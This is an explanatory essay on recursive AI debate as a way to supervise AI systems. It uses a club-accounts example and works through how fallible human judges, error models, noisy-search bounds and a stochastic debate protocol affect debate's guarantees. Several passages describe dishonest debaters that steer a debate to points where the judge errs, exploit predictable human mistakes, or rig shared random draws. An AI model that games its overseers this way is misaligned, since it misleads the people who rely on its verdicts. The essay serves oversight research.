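# How many wrong human answers a recursive debate can survive

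## Recursive debate and the human answers it rests on

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a training method in which the winner gets the reward. If truth is easier to defend than falsehood, both systems should learn to tell the truth. Their central claim was that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they added that only experiment can show whether this holds in a given setting.

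In a recursive debate, the debaters break the original question into smaller ones, pick one, break that up in turn, and continue until they reach something a person can settle quickly. The human never rules on the original question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One system, the author, wrote the change, and another, the critic, claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can settle the dispute about the whole change by looking up the version, without anyone having read the whole change.

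Recursive debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. One example in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper is counting the primes in a large range. The first debater states the total and the total for the lower half of the range. If the overall count is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and the second debater says which. The first debater then splits that half, and so on. For a range of about a billion numbers, thirty halvings lead to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime and, along the way, that the sums add up. But a mistake in that final check can overturn a correct count. The paper's mathematical analysis avoids this problem because it replaces the human with an algorithm whose answers count as correct.

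### One tree, two debates

Suppose the claim under debate is that a small club's treasurer has drawn up the year's accounts correctly. The year's accounts are correct if both half-years are, a half-year is correct if both its quarters are, and a quarter is correct if its income and spending each match the paperwork.

```
                    The year's accounts are correct
                   /                               \
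           January-June                        July-December
           /          \                        /           \
     Jan-March     April-June            July-Sept       Oct-Dec
      /    \         /    \               /    \         /    \
     1      2       3      4             5      6       7      8

     odd numbers: does the income match the paperwork?
     even numbers: does the spending match the paperwork?
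```

The eight questions at the bottom are the leaves, and the human who answers them is the judge, H. The depth, d, is the number of breakdowns between the original question and a leaf, which is three here.

Alice, the first debater, says whether the accounts are correct. At each level, she gives an answer for both branches, and these must be consistent with her answer one level up. For example, if she called the year correct, she must call both halves correct. Bob, the second debater, chooses which branch to dispute. After three choices, the debate reaches a leaf. The judge answers it, and Alice wins if the judge's answer agrees with hers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) ends its debates by the same rule.

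Suppose the accounts are correct throughout, and Alice says so. Bob has to defend a falsehood, and picks July to December, then July to September, then spending. The judge adds up the receipts, gets the treasurer's figure and answers yes. Alice wins, and would have won on any other path. But suppose one of the receipts is dated 03/07, meaning 3 July, and the judge reads it as 7 March. The judge sets it aside and finds that the rest fall short of the treasurer's figure. The judge answers no, and Alice loses with a true claim, although the judge would have answered the other seven leaves correctly.

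For the second debate, suppose the treasurer forgot to enter a membership fee received in August. Leaf 5 is then false, and so is the claim about the year. Alice, now dishonest, insists that the accounts are correct. Bob has found the missing fee and steers the debate to July to December, then to July to September, then to income. The judge sees that the fee is missing and answers no, so Bob wins. But if the judge overlooks the fee, Alice wins with a false claim, so one wrong answer again decides the debate.

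The first debate is more fragile than the second. A wrong "no" at any of its eight leaves is enough for Bob to win, because Bob chooses which sub-questions to pursue. Choosing them to reach a leaf where the judge is wrong is called steering. In the second debate, only an error at leaf 5 can let Alice win, since Bob has no reason to visit the other leaves. The difference comes from the rule for combining answers, under which one incorrect part makes the whole answer incorrect. A rule such as "correct if most parts are correct" would spread the risk differently. In most protocols, Alice can also steer to some extent, because Alice decides how to break a question down.

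### The long way round

Suppose someone put all eight leaves to the judge and combined the answers by the agreed rule. Call the rule M and the verdict from this full computation M(H). The club could do this in an afternoon, but with two branches at each step and a depth of twenty there are more than a million leaves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, describes M as a computation that would take too many resources to run, because it follows every sub-question to the bottom and needs a judge at every leaf. Debate is a shorter way to reach the same result.

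In the receipt example, the judge who misreads the date would answer "no" at leaf 6 and "yes" at every other leaf. A single "no" makes M output "the accounts are not correct", so that is M(H). The debate reached the same result without going through every leaf, so the debate itself worked correctly.

So anyone who wants to trust the verdict needs two separate claims, and Buhl and colleagues list them separately. One is that the debate yields M(H), or something very close to it. The other is that M(H) is true, even though H makes mistakes. (Since real training only comes close to M(H), they ask that small disturbances of it be true as well, at least for most tasks.)

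Either claim can fail while the other holds. The misread date undermines only the second. In the example of the missing membership fee, only the first fails if Bob can tell from the bank balance that something is wrong but has no idea where. This judge would answer all eight leaves correctly, so M(H) is true. But Bob has to guess at each of three forks, so he reaches leaf 5 one time in eight. Researchers use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Buhl and colleagues regard such arguments as the main threat to the claim that debate yields M(H), and several of the newer protocols are designed to deal with them.

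Human error threatens the other claim, that M would give a safe answer if run in full. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that the mathematical models of debate assume this. If H's answers contain random noise, M has to query H enough times to correct for it. If H is systematically wrong on some questions, M has to avoid them by using different ones. Irving calls this "a lot to ask of M", which seems right, because M is a rule for combining answers that someone has to design without knowing where H goes wrong.

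### What "honest" means in the theorems

The theorems about debate mostly concern the claim that debate yields M(H), though their wording makes this easy to miss. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement, H, as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but cannot be inspected. The best-known theorems on how a weak checker can verify the work of one powerful system no longer hold when that work depends on a black box. The paper recovers efficient checking by making two systems compete.

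A debate protocol must meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that a debater defending a true answer can win with at least a stated probability, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that a debater defending a false answer loses with at least a stated probability, whatever that debater tries, provided the opponent plays as the protocol prescribes. Both probabilities must be above one half, and repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome can then raise them.

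In these definitions, the "true" answer is M(H), the answer the computation gives when it consults the oracle. Li and colleagues make this explicit for the leaves, where the correct answer is by definition whatever the oracle returns, so the oracle cannot be wrong.

In the first debate, with the misread date, the definition makes the Alice who calls the accounts correct the dishonest debater, so soundness guarantees that a competent Bob will beat her. The Alice who is guaranteed to win says that the accounts are wrong, that July to December is wrong, that July to September is wrong, that the spending in that quarter is wrong, and that everything else is fine. The judge will side with her at the leaf whichever branch Bob disputes, so completeness holds but guarantees that a false claim wins.

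An honest debater in the sense of the theorems must therefore answer as the judge would, mistakes included. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this point in their 2023 paper when they connect their model to practice. A real debater uses what it learned in training to predict the answer a human would give, whereas a debater in the model consults the oracle. Humans spend time only on the questions that the judge actually has to answer. A debater that predicts the judge's misreading breaks no rules, and training will reward it.

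Alice could add to the leaf question that this club writes the day before the month, and a sensible judge would then answer correctly. This is one way M can "ask different questions". But in the model the reworded question is a new question, with its own answer from H, and it helps only if the rules let Alice ask it and the judge believes the explanation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei already worried about the second condition. People have *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and his coauthors thought there must be some threshold of judging ability above which debate works, and left it to experiments to determine whether people reach it.

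### Four kinds of error

The damage a fallible judge does depends on where the wrong answers fall and whether they recur. Four models cover most of the theory.

In the mildest case, errors are *fresh*, meaning that each time someone asks a question, the answer is wrong with probability p (the error rate), independently of earlier answers. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explicitly assume that their oracle's responses are independent, even when the same query is repeated.

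*Persistent* random errors are harder to handle. The standard definition comes from the study of sorting. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which each comparison of two items is wrong with a small fixed probability p, and repeating a comparison always gives the same result.

In the remaining two models, an opponent places the errors. *Bounded* adversarial errors are limited to a number k of wrong answers or a share r of all answers, while *unlimited* adversarial errors have no limit. The classic bounded case is the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking questions, some of which may get a false answer. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) describes this game as the usual framework for computing with errors.

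| Kind of error | Who places the errors | Does asking again help? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random | Chance, anew at each asking | Yes, if right answers are likelier than wrong ones | A tired judge slips while adding a column and gets it right the next time |
| Persistent random | Chance, once for each question | No | A judge takes a smudged 7 for a 1, every time |
| Bounded adversarial | An opponent, up to k answers or a share r | Yes, if the limit is a number of answers, because repeated lies use it up; no, if the limit is a number of questions and each stays wrong | A player of twenty questions who may lie once |
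| Unlimited adversarial | An opponent, without limit | No | A bribed witness who lies whenever a lie is useful |

If the opponent may falsify a share of the answers, such as one in ten, asking more questions also allows more lies. Repeating questions therefore helps less than it does when the limit is a fixed number of lies.

Not all human mistakes belong in the first row. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training, and say that only systematic ones should cause concern. That is reasonable for fresh errors, but persistent errors do not average out in the same way, even when they are randomly distributed, because the judge gives the same wrong answer each time the question returns. The misread date is worse still. A judge who takes 03/07 for a date in March will probably misread 04/08 and 05/09 in the same way, so these errors are correlated, whereas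 the persistent random model treats errors on different questions as independent. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws of reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. None of these looks much like random error. The adversarial models are useful here even if nobody is trying to corrupt the judge. They assume that errors fall in the worst possible places, which is cautious when the actual pattern is unknown.

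Bob can also steer the debate to an error that chance has placed. Suppose each of the club's eight leaves has a 5% chance of being persistently wrong, independently of the others, and the accounts are correct. If Bob picks a path blindly, the judge has a 5% chance of erring at the leaf he reaches. If Bob knows the judge well enough to predict the errors, he wins whenever *any* leaf is wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. He could not do this with fresh errors at the same rate, because he could not predict them.

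In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, debate made the judge's errors rarer but less scattered. The judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were fairly scattered. When an honest debater and a liar, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies clustered on two digits, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the rules, which let debaters reveal only non-blank pixels, but the liar's wins were still concentrated where this particular judge was easiest to fool.

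### The question left open in 2023

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras include the judge's errors among the open problems at the end of their 2023 paper. They write that human judgement is fallible, and that in practice a trained model will often stand in for the human, adding errors of its own. Their protocol for a judge whose answers vary when the same question is repeated addresses part of this problem, but it doesn't cover an oracle that is simply wrong on some set of questions. They ask whether debate can still work if the oracle may "make errors on an arbitrary subset of limited size", or if it makes arbitrary errors on a randomly chosen subset.

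In the table's terms, the first version covers bounded adversarial errors and the second covers persistent random ones. In both, the errors are tied to particular questions, so the easiest remedy, asking the same question again, doesn't help.

The first version also doesn't specify what the size of the subset is measured against, which might be the leaves of one particular tree or all the questions anyone could put to a judge. These limits are very different because the leaves of any one tree are a tiny part of all possible questions. A judge could be right on nearly everything and still be wrong on every leaf that matters to one debate. Irving's 2025 assumption that the judge errs on at most a small share of questions drawn from some distribution gives the limit a definite form but leaves open which distribution to use.

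The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem for outside researchers whether a debater could block queries that exploit systematic human bias. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which does without the second debater, assumes that M's output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change, on the grounds that human judgement is "already error-prone" and an output that depends on every single answer would not mean very much. The club's accounts are an example of such an output, since one "no" among the eight answers decides the result.

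## Random errors and what repeated questions buy

Errors are easiest to correct when they are independent each time a question is asked, because a second answer is then new evidence. Suppose the judge errs with probability p < ½ each time, and someone asks the same yes-or-no question m times and takes the majority answer. On average, a share p of the answers will be wrong. The vote fails only if at least half are wrong, so the share of wrong answers has to exceed its average by at least ½ − p.

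To see how unlikely that is, let X be the number of wrong answers and s any positive number. Whenever the vote fails, X is at least m/2 and exp(s(X − m/2)) is at least 1, so the chance of failure is no larger than the average value of that expression. Because the answers are independent, the average splits into m equal factors, one per answer. A lemma due to Wassily Hoeffding puts each factor at no more than exp(s²/8 − s(½ − p)). The best choice of s is 4(½ − p), which gives

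chance that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−2m(½ − p)²).

The number of repeats needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin ½ − p, where p is the judge's error rate. A judge who is right 55% of the time has a quarter of the margin of one who is right 70% of the time, and so needs sixteen times as many repeats.

Suppose a procedure relies on twenty questions, with p = 0.3, and its overall chance of failing must be at most 1%. Each majority vote can then fail with probability at most 0.05%, since twenty times 0.05% is 1%. The bound requires exp(−0.08m) to be about 0.0005, so m is about 95 and the whole procedure takes about 1,900 answers. The bound overestimates the number of repeats needed per question, which an exact binomial calculation puts at 63.

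A fixed number of repeats also wastes answers on questions that are already settled. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse the alternative of repeating a question only until one answer is far enough ahead of the other. At p = 0.3, each "yes" beyond the number of "no" answers multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7/3, so a lead of nine brings the chance of error below 0.05%. The right answer's lead grows by an average of 0.4 per answer, so a question needs 22.5 answers on average to reach a lead of nine, and the twenty questions need 450 instead of 1,900.

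The club's debate needs far less than that, because the judge is asked about only one leaf. For a single question and a 1% chance of failure, a lead of six is enough. Reaching it takes 15 answers on average, however deep the tree is. The larger totals apply when a verdict depends on many answers, as in the full computation or in the prime-counting debate, where the judge also checks the sums on the way down.

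### Searching with a weight on every candidate

Finding one item among about a million (2²⁰) by repeated halving also takes twenty yes-or-no questions. Imagine a ledger with that many entries, in which the running balance goes wrong at one unknown entry and stays wrong. A judge can look at any entry and say whether the balance is already off. Making each of the twenty answers safe before moving on would work, with the numbers of repetitions just given, but it ignores what later answers reveal about earlier ones. If a wrong first answer sends the search into the wrong half of the ledger, the answers that follow will mostly point towards the edge of that half, which is a sign of an error at the start.

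Noisy binary search uses this evidence by giving every candidate a weight, its probability of being the target, and never ruling any out. In a ledger of eight entries, each starts at 1/8. The judge, with p = 0.3, says that the balance is already wrong after entry 4. The search multiplies the weights of entries 1 to 4 by 0.7 and those of entries 5 to 8 by 0.3, then rescales them to add up to one. The first four entries now have 17.5% each and the others 7.5%. The next question should split the total weight as evenly as possible, so it is about the balance after entry 3, where the split is 52.5% to 47.5%. The judge says that the balance is still right there. After the same kind of update, entry 4 has 25% and the other seven have about 10.7% each. This update rule is Bayes' theorem applied once per answer, and Ben Or and Hassidim (2008) write it out in *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via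 Adaptive Learning*.

How fast the weights settle depends on how much information each answer provides. If the two halves are equally likely beforehand, the searcher starts with one bit of uncertainty. After an answer that is wrong with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 0.881 bits at p = 0.3. Each answer therefore provides 1 − H(p) bits, or 0.119 at p = 0.3. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* that this is the capacity of a communication channel that flips each bit with probability p. Here the channel's input is the correct answer and its output is the judge's answer. Identifying one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits, so to leading order the search needs log₂(n)/(1 − H(p)) answers. For a million candidates and p = 0.3, that is 20/0.119, or about 168 answers.

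The leading term leaves out the price of being nearly certain at the end, and the fact that the weights rarely divide into exact halves. Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov dealt with both in 1974. When the target is equally likely to be anywhere, as Gu and Xu report, their method needs on average at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1−p)/p)) / (1 − H(p))

answers, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With δ = 1%, the bound comes to about 235. Computer scientists largely overlooked the result, probably because it was available only in Russian until recently, according to Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*. They replace the last term in the numerator with the constant 3. That makes the bound slightly worse here, at 250 answers, but better for reliable judges, because the older term grows without limit as p approaches zero. Of the 250, the permitted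 failure rate accounts for 56 and the constant for 25. When no pair of equal halves exists, both methods pick at random between the two questions closest to an even split, with probabilities chosen so that on average the split is even.

Ben Or and Hassidim arrived at the same leading term, apparently without knowing the Russian paper. The published version, *The Bayesian learner is optimal for noisy binary search* (2008), bounds the excess by the order of log log n. Dereniowski and colleagues found two gaps in the proof. It treats the answers within a stretch of the list as independent coin flips, although earlier answers determine which positions the search queries. It also divides the total information needed by the average gain per question, a step that requires a further theorem. Their own proofs close these gaps, so the leading term is still correct.

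Gu and Xu give the sharpest formula for the average. For large n, the average number of answers needed is (1−δ) log₂(n)/(1−H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ)/((1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p)), and no method can do better except in smaller terms. In the example this suggests about 194 answers, 27 of which come from the second term. Those 27 are enough for two very reliable comparisons, which a search needs because it has to confirm its result against the neighbour on either side. The factor 1 − δ appears because a method that may fail 1% of the time can save answers by giving up immediately in nearly 1% of its runs.

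All these figures are averages, so a judge with a fixed budget needs a reserve for unlucky runs. *Noisy searching* (2021), an earlier version of the paper by Dereniowski and colleagues, puts this reserve at the order of √(log n · log(1/δ)) bits, in addition to a term of order log(1/δ).

The table shows how many answers it takes to find one of 2²⁰ candidates with at most a 1% chance of failure. Without errors, it would take 20.

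| Error rate p | Fixed repeats, majority bound | Asking until one answer leads (Gu and Xu), average | Weights, leading term only | Weights, proved average (Dereniowski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 480 | 100 | 38 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 1,900 | 450 | 168 | 250 |
| 0.45 | 30,400 | 7,600 | 2,770 | 4,100 |

The difference between the second and third columns comes from stopping early, which works for any set of questions. Weights give a further saving only when all the questions concern one hidden target. They don't help with twenty unrelated leaves, because an answer about one leaf is no evidence about another.

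*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) describes a search without weights, as a walk on the tree of halvings. At each node, the searcher first checks that the target lies within the node's range by comparing it with both ends. If the check fails, the searcher goes back up one level. Otherwise, the searcher asks the halving question and goes down. Repeating the questions a few times at each node makes a step go in the right direction with probability at least two thirds, so the walk gains at least a third of a level per step on average and eventually reverses any mistake. The number of answers needed is on the order of log(n/δ), as with weights, but with a larger constant.

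Real judges don't have a single known error rate. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) lets the error rate differ from question to question. One of its examples is placing a new tennis player on a club's ranking ladder, where a match against someone of similar strength is less informative than a match against someone much weaker. If every error rate is at least ε below one half, on the order of log(n)/ε² questions are enough, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Simple repetition would need an extra factor of log log n, because each of the log n comparisons has to be reliable enough for all of them to be right. Karp and Kleinberg avoid this factor both with weights and with backtracking. Their approach also works when ε is not known in advance, though it takes slightly more questions.

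The independence assumption is harder to drop. If the judge's last three mistakes make a fourth more likely, a run of agreeing answers is weaker evidence than the formulas assume. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) allows some correlation between errors. It requires only that the probability of any whole pattern of errors stay below a constant times a power of its probability if errors were independent. A search with built-in checks still has a guarantee under this condition, though a weaker one than under independent errors. The condition limits long runs of errors, so it does not cover a judge who misreads every date.

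### Why some verdicts cost more than others

Unlike the search for one hidden item, the full computation combines many separate leaves, and the number of extra questions needed to handle fresh errors depends on the rule for combining them. Feige and colleagues study this with *noisy decision trees*, in which a procedure computes a yes-or-no function of N yes-or-no inputs. It asks about one input at a time, choosing each question based on the answers so far, and each answer is wrong with some constant probability. A procedure that would take d questions without errors can always repeat each one about log(d/δ) times, for a total of order d log(d/δ). Feige and colleagues asked when the logarithm of d can be avoided.

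Computing the OR of N inputs, which is true if at least one input is true, takes on the order of N log(1/δ) questions, so the overhead per input doesn't grow with N. The same holds for AND, the club's rule, since the accounts are correct only if all the leaves are. Parity, which asks whether the number of true inputs is even, takes on the order of N log(N/δ) questions. Without errors, each of these functions requires N questions.

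The method for OR that needs few questions works like a knockout tournament, and Feige and colleagues compare a version of it to the NBA championship. Suppose we want to find the best of N teams when the better team sometimes loses. Each pair of teams can play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. The number of teams halves each round while the series lengthen slowly, so the total stays below 3N games. Multiplying the length of every series by a constant times log(1/δ) makes the result as reliable as required. In OR, a true input among false ones corresponds to the strongest team. For the accounts, we would ask the judge about every leaf a moderate number of times, then ask again only about the leaves that drew mostly "no". False alarms drop out from pass to pass, while a real fault keeps drawing "no".

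Parity has no equivalent of the losing team. Every input matters as much as every other, and a single mistaken one reverses the result. Suppose someone asks a judge with p = 0.3 about a thousand inputs, five times each. On average, two or three of the inputs will draw five wrong answers in a row, and nothing distinguishes them from the inputs that drew five right ones. To make such cases unlikely, the number of repeats has to grow with log N. (Two mistakes may cancel and leave the parity right by accident. Feige and colleagues name this as a major obstacle to proving lower bounds, because a procedure can reach the right result for the wrong reason.)

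In a large tree, computing OR takes far fewer answers than getting every leaf right. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for small δ, OR requires log(1/δ) divided by (1−2p) log((1−p)/p) answers per input. At p = 0.3 and δ = 1%, that is about 14 answers per leaf, whether the tree has eight leaves or a million. Getting all of a million leaves right with 99% probability takes about 55 answers per leaf if each question is repeated until one answer leads by a sufficient margin.

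A majority rule belongs with parity here. For the function that is true if at least K of the N inputs are, Feige and colleagues prove a cost of order N log(m/δ), where m is the smaller of K and N − K. If K is one, that is the cost of OR. If K is half of N, the full logarithm is back, because the procedure has to cope with near-ties, in which one leaf can decide the outcome. So the rule "correct if most parts are correct", which makes a verdict less dependent on any single leaf, is more expensive to compute with a judge who makes fresh errors than the fragile rule that requires every part to be correct. (This concerns a single vote over all the leaves. Majorities nested inside majorities behave differently.)

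The general principle took much longer to establish. In *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, Gu, Li and Xu (2025) proved that any function with total influence of order N needs on the order of N log N questions. Total influence, I, is the number of inputs that would each flip the result if changed alone, averaged over all combinations of inputs. For the parity of eight leaves it is 8, because any change flips the parity. For the club's AND it is 1/16, because in nearly all of the 256 combinations at least two leaves are "no" and changing one makes no difference. In *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, Gu, Li and Xu (2026) extended the result to every function, with a minimum of order I log I questions. This lower bound shows that parity needs the logarithmic factor, but it does not show the same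 for AND.

AND avoids the extra logarithmic factor in the number of questions only if the questioner can choose later questions based on earlier answers. Reischuk and Schmeltz showed in 1991, in a result cited by the 2026 paper, that a questioner who fixes all the questions in advance needs that factor for any function that has some combination of inputs where flipping any one of many inputs changes the result. AND is such a function, since this happens when all the leaves are "yes". A club that sends the judge a fixed questionnaire therefore needs the extra questions.

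### When asking again gives the same answer

If the judge's errors are persistent, asking the same question 95 times gives the same answer every time. The remaining option is to ask different questions that bear on the same point, an approach whose theory is best developed for sorting.

In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) consider n items whose true order is unknown. Someone has compared every pair once, and each comparison is right with probability at least ½ + γ, independently of the others. Their first example is a football league in which each pair of teams meets once. They look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest results and ask how far it can be from the true order.

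The main step applies the majority bound again. A false ranking that disagrees with the true one about d pairs fits the results at least as well only if at least half of those d comparisons came out wrong, which has probability at most exp(−2dγ²). This is the earlier formula with γ in place of ½ − p and d different pairs in place of m repeats. A badly wrong ranking disagrees with the true one about many pairs, so it is very unlikely to fit the results best. There are many such rankings, but their number grows slowly enough that the sum of their probabilities stays small. With high probability, the displacements of all n items in the best-fitting ranking add up to at most a constant times n, and each item is within O(log n) places of its true position.

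Braverman and Mossel's algorithm finds that ranking in time bounded by a fixed power of n, but Geissmann and colleagues calculated that the power their proof allows is more than four million at p = 0.3. Geissmann and colleagues' own algorithm is equally accurate and runs in order n log n time, as sorting does without errors. It requires p to be below 1/4 if all pairs have the same error rate, and below 1/11 if only an upper limit on the rates is known.

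Searching works for any p below one half. Suppose someone wants to place a new item in a long sorted list and needs to know whether it belongs above or below position 500. Comparing it with item 500 repeatedly is useless, but comparing it once with each of the 95 items from position 453 to 547 is as good as getting 95 fresh answers if the new item belongs outside that stretch, because all 95 comparisons then have the same right answer. Geissmann and colleagues show that a search that compares the new item with different items takes time of order log n and ends near the right place. The search works even if the list is only roughly sorted, with an error proportional to the list's disorder.

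The method stops working close to the target. If the new item belongs at position 505, the 95 comparisons do not all have the same right answer, so they can no longer be combined as evidence for one answer. Two neighbours in the true order have no third item between them, so no other comparison can determine their order, and, as Braverman and Mossel put it, "we are only given one noisy bit".

Geissmann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover what is missing. If two neighbours are exchanged, together with all their comparison results, an algorithm receives the same data as before and gives the same output, which is right in one situation and wrong in the other. Only the comparison between the two neighbours affects the relative probability of the situations, making one p/(1−p) times as likely as the other. Any algorithm therefore puts two neighbours in the wrong order with probability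 at least ½ · p/(1−p), however long it runs. At p = 0.3, this minimum is 21% for neighbours, 4% for items two places apart and 0.7% for items three places apart. In a list of a thousand items, the displacements then add up to at least 107 places on average.

A leaf in a debate can resemble either case. To check whether the club received a membership fee in August, the judge could look at the bank statement, the receipt book and the member's card, and the right answers should agree. With a 5% chance of a persistent error at each of the eight leaves, a Bob who could predict the errors won 34% of the time. If the judge instead settled each leaf by the majority of three such checks, with independent errors at the same rate, the chance of a wrong leaf would drop to 0.7% and Bob's chance of winning to about 6%. The judge would have to give only three answers instead of one, since the debate still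 reaches only one leaf. Repeated checks don't help with a leaf that only one document can settle, and they help little if all three documents carry the date that the judge misreads.

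## A debate protocol for a judge whose answers vary

If a judge always gives the same answer to the same question, a single question can settle a debate. In the simplest protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, Alice writes out a complete run of M, including the answer she expects from the judge at every step. Bob points to one step, and the judge answers the question at that step. If Alice's verdict is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and an honest Bob can find one.

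This stops working when the judge's answers vary. If 30% of the answers to a question would be "yes", both "yes" and "no" are possible, and Bob cannot show that either is wrong. A dishonest Alice could write down whichever answer suits her at every step, and so produce a run of M that is possible but very unlikely. The paper's main protocol prevents this by making Alice commit to probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain where the probabilities come from in the version they published in 2024. Each question to the judge goes to a person picked at random, so asking again means asking someone else. A mistake that one person would make every time then counts as variation if other people would not make it. If 40% of people read 03/07 as a date in March, the judge misreads the club's receipt 40% of the time.

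### From a stated probability to a verdict

The verdict M(H) varies because the judge's answers do. The theorem covers problems on which M outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the true answer is "yes", and below 1/3 when it is "no". Alice claims that the probability is at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. They go through all T steps of M in order, rather than down a single path of a tree as in the club's debate. Each step produces a 1 or a 0, which is either an answer from the judge or the result of applying M's rules to earlier steps.

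1. Alice states the probability that the next result is a 1, given the earlier results it depends on. If the step is a question to the judge, this is the share of people who would say "yes".
2. Alice and Bob jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is no larger than Alice's probability, the result is a 1. Otherwise it is a 0.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it because he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
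5. If Bob stops the debate, the verifier, meaning whoever applies the rules, puts the disputed question to the judge many times. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from Alice's number, and Alice wins if it is close enough.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, the last result is the verdict.

Neither debater may draw the random number alone. Suppose M asks ten questions, each with a 50% chance of a "yes", and accepts the claim only if all ten answers are "yes", which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening. If Alice drew the numbers, she could correctly state 50% each time, choose 0.1 as every "random" number and win, and Bob would have no false probability to challenge. If Bob drew them, he could defeat a true claim in the same way.

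In the protocol, each debater therefore asks a separate copy of the other for a number. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is uniformly random too, so one honest debater is enough. The copies must be separate because a debater who saw the other number first could choose its own to produce any result. (*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), examines how questioning separate copies, or cross-examination, can also reduce how much of a debate the judge has to inspect.) A version that Irving (2023) presented in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* makes the draw a fixed part of the rules instead of leaving it to the debaters.

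The 2023 paper illustrates the protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. M is a plan in ordinary language to find the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results. The judge decides whether a flaw is "clear". Suppose Alice leaves out a study and gives a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob stops the debate there, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if about three quarters of them see a clear flaw and loses if only half do. She also loses if nearly all do, because her probability was wrong even though leaving out the study was reasonable.

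### When small shifts add up

A finite number of answers can show only that Alice's probability is roughly right, so she can be slightly off at every step without losing. How much that matters depends on M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure M's sensitivity by comparing the judge H with any other judge H′. M is *K-Lipschitz* at H if

|P(M(H) = yes) − P(M(H′) = yes)| ≤ K · max |P(H(z) = yes) − P(H′(z) = yes)|,

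where the maximum is over all questions z. In words, if no answer's probability shifts by more than Δ, the verdict's probability shifts by at most KΔ. The paper requires this for every input to M at once. The computer-checked proof described in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* requires it only for the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

K never has to be larger than T. If M runs with each judge using the same random numbers, the two answers at each step differ with probability at most Δ, so the probability that the runs ever differ is at most TΔ. But if K is close to T, shifting each answer's probability by only 1/T can substantially change the verdict's probability.

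Suppose M asks 1,000 questions to which one judge would always say "yes" and another would say "yes" 99.9% of the time. The effect of this difference depends on how M combines the answers.

| M's verdict is "yes" if | Chance of "yes" after the shift | K |
|---|---|---|
| one answer, picked at random, is "yes" | 99.9% | 1 |
| most answers are "yes" | almost 100% | about 2 |
| all answers are "yes" | 37% | 1,000 |
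| the number of "no" answers is even | 57% | 1,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition with a similar contrast, between the average of a population's answers and their parity. Any estimate of how people would answer contains small errors, so they consider it almost meaningless to ask for a result that such errors can overturn. Their argument is convincing for parity, but less so for the rule that everything must be correct. Their motivating example is a law or contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and every passage has to be right. If M accepts a contract only when the judge approves every passage, K can be as large as the number of passages.

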